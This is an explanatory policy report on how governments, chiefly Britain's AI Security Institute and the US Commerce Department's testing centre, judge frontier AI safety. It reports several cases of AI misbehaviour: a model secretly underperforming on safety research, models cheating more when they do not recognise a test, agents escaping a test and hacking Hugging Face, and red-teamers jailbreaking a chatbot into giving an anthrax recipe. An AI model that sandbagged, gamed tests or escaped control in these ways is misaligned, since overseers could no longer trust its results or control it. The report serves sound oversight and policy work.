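# How governments can judge AI safety: expert bodies, their track record and the risk of concentrated power

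## What governments have to judge about AI, and why it is hard

A government that oversees advanced AI has to judge whether a particular system is safe, much as it does for a medicine, an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. The systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them. Officials may need to judge a model before a company releases it, or after an accident involving a model already in use. They have to make a technical judgement about how the system behaves or will behave, and a policy choice about what to do.

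Lawmakers began requiring AI safety tests before many of those tests existed. The EU's AI Act, which won final approval in May 2024, obliges the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared such rules in the EU, the US and China with the state of research. For many of the risks the rules covered, nobody had yet written an evaluation, and it was often unclear how far to trust the evaluations that did exist. The International AI Safety Report 2025, as quoted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, still warned that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks. Testing has improved a good deal since then, though much more for some dangers than for others.

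### Alignment and misuse

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it does not. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a model obeys a user who means harm. For example, a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network may be working exactly as instructed. Developers build in restrictions against such requests, and users look for ways to get around them, called jailbreaks. Jailbreaks blur the line between misuse and misalignment a little, because the developer intended the model to refuse. But the harmful aim still comes from a person, so the remedies are stronger safeguards, checks on customers and ordinary policing.

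A misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious user. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, called this kind of silent sabotage perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do, because it could help produce a misaligned successor. Mowshowitz finds the discovery alarming even if this model is not directly dangerous. Either way, the concealment is a serious fault, because people who do not know that a model is holding back will trust its results.

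### Why alignment is harder to test than capability

Most government testing so far measures dangerous capabilities, above all hacking. For instance, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. One clear success in such a test proves that the model has the capability, though a failure is weaker evidence, because a better set-up might have brought the skill out. Alignment is harder to demonstrate. One bad act reveals a fault, but no amount of good behaviour in tests can rule one out, because a claim that a model is aligned covers every situation it will ever meet. OpenAI acknowledged this when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability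 across settings".

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is growing. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures that Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. An investigator reviewed the record of each audit conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator with only those figures would know that many results were suspect, but not whether the awareness made the model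 look better or worse.

peralice (2026) measured this effect in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming test with exploitable flaws, so awareness of being tested does not prevent all cheating. If the result holds more widely, an official test that looks like a test would record a rate near 7%, while the rate in customers' use would be near 34%.

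Governments also lack precedents for the AI failures that worry them most. An aviation regulator can study past crashes, but failures such as a model escaping its operators' control and staying out of it may never have happened. There is therefore no record from which to estimate how often they occur, and no known case on which to try out a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, points out that research on misalignment often means forecasting what future systems will do. It adds that detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is itself hard.

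Finally, the developer holds the model and most of the data about it, so outside testers depend on the developer even when cooperation goes well. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example of pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. The biosecurity group SecureBio examined OpenAI's model for biological misuse. OpenAI gave the group access on October 26, supplied special versions with some or all safeguards removed, and received the final report on November 13, four days before the launch. SecureBio found that an early version, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests that it should have refused. OpenAI then sent a version that refused all of them. Throughout, OpenAI controlled the dates, the versions and the access. Testing for misalignment rather than misuse would probably also require records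 of training, internal incidents, and the model's behaviour inside the company.

Outsiders who rely on published figures are worse placed. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, as 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed the figure to 2% and revised four other measures, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model. That may well be true, but a government without its own access to the model could not have told which number was right.

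### Experts disagree too

A minister facing these difficulties would naturally ask specialists. The TASTE study gives some idea of how far specialists agree, though on the related question of which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals for them to assess. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

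When researchers working alone chose between two proposals, they agreed with colleagues they were not paired with 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that another human expert would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs of proposals 77% of the time. Agreement on a typical pair would be lower, because the test includes only the clearest cases.

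In the recorded discussions, about 17% of the differences arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would resolve most of those. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Careful reading does not remove disagreements like these, and a government's advisers would have them too.

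AI models did no better as judges. The best, Fable 5, agreed with the expert labels on 60% of the pairs, and every other model scored within the range of chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues found that strong performance on other tests did not carry over to this one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here.

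These percentages measure only how well a person or a model predicts what certain experts prefer. Nobody carried out the 135 research projects to see which would succeed, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. The ten experts came from two organisations, and similar training may have given them similar preferences. They also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The comparison with the models was uneven too, because the humans talked to each other and the models did not. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred.

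By contrast, the best model outperformed human experts on problems where experiments supply a measurable answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The two studies cannot be compared cleanly because they used different tasks and partly different models. But they suggest that governments can soon hand much of the measurable testing to machines, and that this will help least with alignment, where no one knows the correct answers.

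### Those who know and those who decide

Even a perfect technical assessment of a model would not settle whether to release it. In April 2026 AISI's tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to Anthropic's Mythos in its ability to carry out a cyberattack. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and trusted its safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Whether to accept a risk depends on who bears it, who gains and what the alternatives are, and expertise in machine learning gives no one special authority on those questions. Reuel and colleagues, who want far more technical staff in government, also say that governing AI involves value-laden decisions.

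The officials who understand an AI system are usually not the ones with the authority to make decisions about it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the talks on AI safety that the US and China agreed to hold in 2026, calls this the expertise-authority gap. Within the US government, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has the most testing expertise. It can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or stop a release, and companies work with it voluntarily. Agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) have far more influence, but they specialise in adversaries and networks, which takes different skills from interpreting a benchmark or judging how a model's behaviour changes with the conditions of its use. The classified testing that a presidential order set up in June 2026 is also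 voluntary and focuses on hacking.

China has a similar problem, though its institutions are arranged differently. Its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake in AI, and a technical network has begun to form, but Asia Society finds no body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It blames this gap for the failure of an earlier US-Chinese dialogue, which opened in Geneva in May 2024 under diplomats and White House staff without technical capacity and did not continue after the US president changed, although the change of president may be enough to explain that. Still, two governments can hardly agree on a danger threshold if neither has an office with the ability to measure it and the authority to act on the result.

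The gap is narrower for nuclear weapons. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of them, has assessed in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The US government already had the knowledge to judge this because it had made nuclear weapons itself. It has no such advantage on alignment, where most of the experts work for the companies that officials would be judging.

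Governments could respond by putting expertise and authority into a single strong office. That would speed up decisions but make the office's mistakes harder to catch. At the extreme, it leads to a concentration of power, in which so few people control advanced AI that courts, legislatures, rivals and voters can no longer check them.

### A worked example: what an alarm is worth

Invented numbers show how judgement and decision fit together. Suppose that 1 frontier model in 20 is dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

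| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are true, or about 30%. The test seems accurate, but its alarms are wrong more than twice as often as they are right because sound models are so much more common than misaligned ones. A pass is more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 models that pass are misaligned, about 1 in 86.

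Whether the government should halt a release after an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that halting a sound model wastes $100 million and that correct decisions cost nothing. After an alarm there are 95 sound models for every 40 misaligned ones, so a halt is worthwhile if releasing a misaligned model would do more than about $240 million of damage (95 ÷ 40 × $100 million). After a pass, the same calculation gives a threshold of about $8.6 billion. It makes sense for officials to follow the test if they expect damage between those two figures. Those who expect less should release even the models that raise an alarm, and those who expect more should hold back even the models that pass. Officials can therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about what to do.

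The answer also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If only 1 model in 100 is misaligned, about 7% of alarms are true. If models that recognise the test behave well during it, and the catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, about 1 in 30 models that pass is misaligned, instead of 1 in 86. A second test of the same quality, run on the flagged models, would raise the share of true alarms to 77%, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. They may not be, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

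### Six questions for any arrangement

Other fields, from drug approval to nuclear energy, have faced the same problem of expert knowledge and public power and have a much longer record than AI. We can compare them using six questions.

1. Access: could the people who judged examine the thing itself, or did they depend on what its maker chose to show them? For AI this includes versions without safeguards and records of training.
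2. Expertise: did they know enough to form their own view, and did anyone check their past judgements against what happened? Credentials alone are weak evidence where specialists working separately agree about as often as a coin.
3. Independence: who paid them, who could dismiss them, and where did they expect to work next? The pressure can come from the industry or from a minister who wants a particular answer.
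4. Authority: could they stop anything, or only advise? If they only advised, did the person who decided have to respond to the advice?
5. Openness: could outsiders see the evidence, the reasoning and the dissent? Some secrecy has good grounds, since a published hacking test can teach hacking, but it also hides poor work.
6. Correction of errors: when the judgement turned out wrong, who noticed, how long did it take, and who had the power to reverse it? A wrongly halted model can go on sale a few months late. A wrongly released one may be impossible to recall, particularly if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can keep a copy.

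## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain created the world's first state institute for testing frontier models. The idea grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute now tests, told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs, government and national security. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them.

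### From task force to institute

The AI Security Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and dated notices on its website show how quickly it grew. In its first eleven weeks, the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board of machine-learning researchers and national security figures. By the end of October 2023 it had tripled its research capacity, hired from OpenAI and helped set up Britain's fastest supercomputer. Days later, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that Britain would have an AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 the institute was testing models before their release.

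AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has no regulatory power. The government has since rearranged its ministries. Since July 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has attended Cabinet and held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights.

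AISI's staff sets it apart from most of the civil service. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the institute's home page gives over 100 technical staff. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, co-founded the institute and chairs it. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also advises the current prime minister's AI Taskforce, a newer body than the 2023 taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

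Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for a civil servant, but many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. The salary consists of a base and a "technical talent allowance", according to the AI Security Institute's information for applicants, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension.

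Hiring rules were a second obstacle. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, describes some of them in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Name-blind applications and standard interview panels exist for good reasons, but they can make it harder to spot the rare specialists AISI needs. AISI piloted "class approvals", which allow quicker hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. It can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles, but the highest security clearance usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain, so some of its best-informed staff may be unable to share what they know in classified settings.

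The government has backed AISI with £360 million in total. This is not directly comparable with the roughly $10 million that the US testing centre was due to receive in 2026 alone, but AISI is clearly better funded. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives these figures but does not list AISI's share separately.

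### How an evaluation works

AISI can test any model already on the market, and regularly does, but it needs the developer's permission to test one before release. An April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart also provides for joint tests. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Even with early access, AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading companies train their models, which limits their work on alignment most.

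The testers then combine several methods. Ilott and Leung described these in *Our First Year* in November 2024, when AISI had evaluated 16 models. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. The New York Times watched four of them try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

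Neither method shows whether a model would help a real person do harm. The person may be unable to follow the model's instructions, and some of the information may already be available in a library. AISI therefore also runs human uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials. Representative users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much it helps them.

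Such studies need many participants. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 100 novices complete a task with the model and 20 of another 100 complete it without it. The apparent uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups of that size the true figure could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 22. A larger trial would narrow this range but take longer, and the developer may want to launch within weeks. Wallich says that evaluation cycles tend to lag behind deployment, and that some risks surface only once companies and agencies are using a system.

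AISI sends its findings to the developer, which can fix any faults, and to national security bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. It publishes only some of its findings. Ilott and Leung stress that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe. AISI cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

### What it has found

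In December 2025 AISI summarised two years of tests in its Frontier AI Trends Report. Every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. But safeguards were improving, as the time AISI's red team took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works against a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours. That is long enough to discourage a casual user but would not stop a patient and skilled attacker.

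Safeguards also matter less if a similar model is available without them. AISI compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and alter. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when AISI finds a dangerous skill in a closed model, officials have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

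AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, not just single steps. The New York Times reported that in spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. How well this result predicts an attack on a real company depends on how closely the test resembled one and how quickly the company's security staff would respond.

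Alignment has been a smaller and more theoretical part of the work. When Irving joined in April 2024, most of AISI's technical effort went into dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes turning to safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aim was to work out what such an argument would need for models ranging from those too weak to do severe harm to those strong enough for misalignment to matter. Irving judged that every existing technical approach to safety still had important steps left before anyone could confidently rely on it.

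Two years later the institute was no more optimistic. It has studied evaluation awareness, and in December 2026 it reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. In a letter to the prime minister on November 29, it warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The warning was about the whole field rather than any particular model.

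### Whether the findings change decisions

AISI's results lead companies to repair their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities during pre-release evaluations. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says companies try to fix what it finds and report back. These repairs are useful, but they improve products the companies already meant to sell. There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling a release, or delaying one for long, because of an AISI finding. It may have happened in private, and AISI's confidentiality would make it hard to tell.

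The November letter had the clearest effect on a minister. AISI's directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham read that passage to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and said that this intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with the companies and other leaders. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

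The letter's own effect is uncertain. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He also cited a rise in cyberattacks, with more AI-assisted attacks reported in November than in the previous six months combined, and people inside the AI companies had told him that intervention was needed. AISI probably made the warning easier to deliver by giving him an official judgement to quote. But that judgement was an expert forecast, not a test result, and the decisions that followed dealt with diplomacy and the organisation of government and did not restrict any model.

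### Seventeen days without early access

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. It published findings six days after the model was announced, and security experts cited them widely. By September its position looked much weaker. Anthropic did not give it the successor, Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not receive Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna either, all of which launched on September 22.

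The reason was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The British government confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

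Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report to the restoration of access, and conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged position for granted. They are right about the weakness, but access did return, and the companies were complying with their own government and had not fallen out with AISI. A British law requiring early access might not have helped much, because a company caught between the two governments could have obeyed Washington and delayed its British launch. AISI depends on the goodwill of the White House as much as on that of the developers.

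### Industry ties, the new name and secrecy

AISI's critics can also point to the backgrounds of its staff. People who came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind may hope to return, and may share their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks matter. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The decision was expensive, because the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 looked likely to reach $900 billion. The sale removed his direct financial interest, which disclosure alone would not have done.

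The main defence of hiring the rest of the staff from AI companies is that almost nobody else could do the job. AISI's published results also do not look like favours to former employers, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including those of Anthropic and Google. This is reassuring about its misuse testing, because a successful jailbreak is hard to explain away. Assumptions that testers share with their former employers could do more damage in alignment testing, where they must rely on judgement.

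The wider group of people involved in British AI policy is small too. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to a "clear conflict of interest": Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford does not run AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI and ARIA develop large research projects together, which would bring such conflicts closer to AISI.

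The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Wallich says the new name reflects a focus on larger-scale risks, including cybersecurity. The institute still appears to give weight to alignment as well as to hacking and weapons. A month after the change, AISI published its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control, and the 2026 letter was mainly about control. But a body devoted to catastrophic risks is unlikely to catch everyday harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee found that no single body co-ordinates the regulators that might catch such harms.

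AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Ilott and Leung say that results often contain sensitive material, and a working recipe for anthrax plainly should stay private. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking how good AISI's judgement has been. If AISI privately told a company that a model's safeguards were adequate, and they later failed, the public might never learn of the mistake. AISI could reduce this problem without publishing anything dangerous, for example by recording its predictions about each model and releasing them a year later with the outcomes.

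### The argument over a legal basis

Ministers have promised for years to strengthen AISI's legal position. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would define its role, and called this critical to its power and independence. Two years later, Parliament has not passed such an Act.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Onwurah asked in her letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that. On September 14, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator with strong sanctions. Its proposals cover the whole AI industry, from developers to the employers and public bodies that use their systems.

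A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. In October it questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four large AI companies, then AISI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on November 18. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and halt their deployment, the lack of controls on how companies use models internally before release, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, with researchers informing the decision.

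Reformers disagree about whether AISI should enforce any new rules itself. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn it into an independent regulator of frontier models, which would put expertise and authority in one body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also favours an independent AISI, but argues that regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A company that now shows testers an unfinished model and asks for help fixing it might consult its lawyers first if those testers could block the model's release.

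The drawback of the Blair Institute's approach is that another body would have to act on AISI's findings, and would need enough expertise to understand them. A workable compromise might give a separate regulator the power to demand access and stop a release, while AISI did the testing and published its advice. Companies would still be wary of the testers, because the findings could lead to a ban, but the officials who assessed a model would not have to defend the economic and political consequences.

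In a letter on September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. By October 12 the minister was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The immediate plan was only to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already under way, so that hospitals, utilities and other essential services have better protection from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses. None of this would give AISI a right to see a model. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

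Those principles are four "guardrails" that Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt as a "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. Burnham suggested to MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, which would give them a much closer view than AISI has now. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

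On November 30, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who make decisions on behalf of the whole government, so this one could bring AISI's warnings directly to people with the authority to respond. The committee is meant to promote the opportunities of AI as well as manage it safely, so its ministers will have to weigh a warning against the investment it might drive away. The announcement named no other members, and it did not require ministers to publish AISI's advice or explain why they rejected it.

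## The US testing centre in the Commerce Department

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Sunak announced Britain's. The two institutes tested models together in 2024, but the American one has had a more turbulent history. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

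### From safety to "super intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the institute at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It was housed in NIST, which is not a regulator but develops measurements and technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily. NIST was probably an attractive choice because officials needed reliable tests before they could write sensible rules about AI. Its lack of enforcement powers may also have reassured the companies.

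In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST (2025) described the centre's new role as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. Its new duties also included looking for backdoors in foreign AI and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had told an audience in May that "we're not going to regulate it", though he still wanted someone to check whether a model was safe.

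The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Its work stayed much the same, and the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is close to the 2025 version. Under it, the centre is to make voluntary agreements, run unclassified tests and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

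### What the voluntary agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with the institute in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and the government said it had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let the centre test models before release and keep studying them afterwards.

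NIST (2026) described more of the terms in a March presentation. The company waives its terms of service so testers can try jailbreaks that might get an ordinary customer banned. The centre shares its results in confidence with the company, which can use them to improve its safeguards. Separate agreements with outside evaluators, including SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, give the centre access to private benchmarks and data. The centre also chairs a task force called TRAINS, which gives its small team access to specialists it could not employ itself, from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security.

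A company that dislikes the arrangement can withhold its next model from the centre. The centre's one indirect influence over companies is through government purchasing, since NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. A company that does poorly in such an evaluation could lose some government customers, though it could still sell to everyone else.

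### How the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

On May 1, 2026 the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. It then used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of them were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the questions in training. The results for DeepSeek and two American models were:

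| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
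| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

To combine these scores, the centre used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The centre then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

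DeepSeek scored 800 on the resulting scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The centre concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. The table shows that DeepSeek kept up in science and mathematics but fell behind in hacking, abstract puzzles and one of the programming tests. A body whose duties include promoting American AI has a motive to choose benchmarks on which DeepSeek does badly, and the centre guarded against this by fixing its set in advance. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five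 of seven benchmarks.

The eight-month lag is still a rough estimate. Hacking counted for a fifth of the total but had only one benchmark, and the centre estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a sample of the tasks. Britain's AISI, which looked only at hacking, put the same model four to seven months behind closed ones. Both estimates of the lag are well above DeepSeek's own.

### Whether it has tested alignment

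The testing programmes that NIST described in March cover general ability, hacking, chemical and biological dangers, Chinese models, and the hijacking of AI agents. None of them measures alignment. Hijacking, which is a security weakness and not misalignment, happens when an agent carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. To test for it, the centre built a simulated office system with thousands of realistic files.

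The centre has come closest to judging whether a model would deceive its operators or escape their control in its research on how agents cheat in evaluations to get higher scores. This cheating is a form of misalignment, but knowing how often agents cheat on a benchmark is far from enough to judge either risk.

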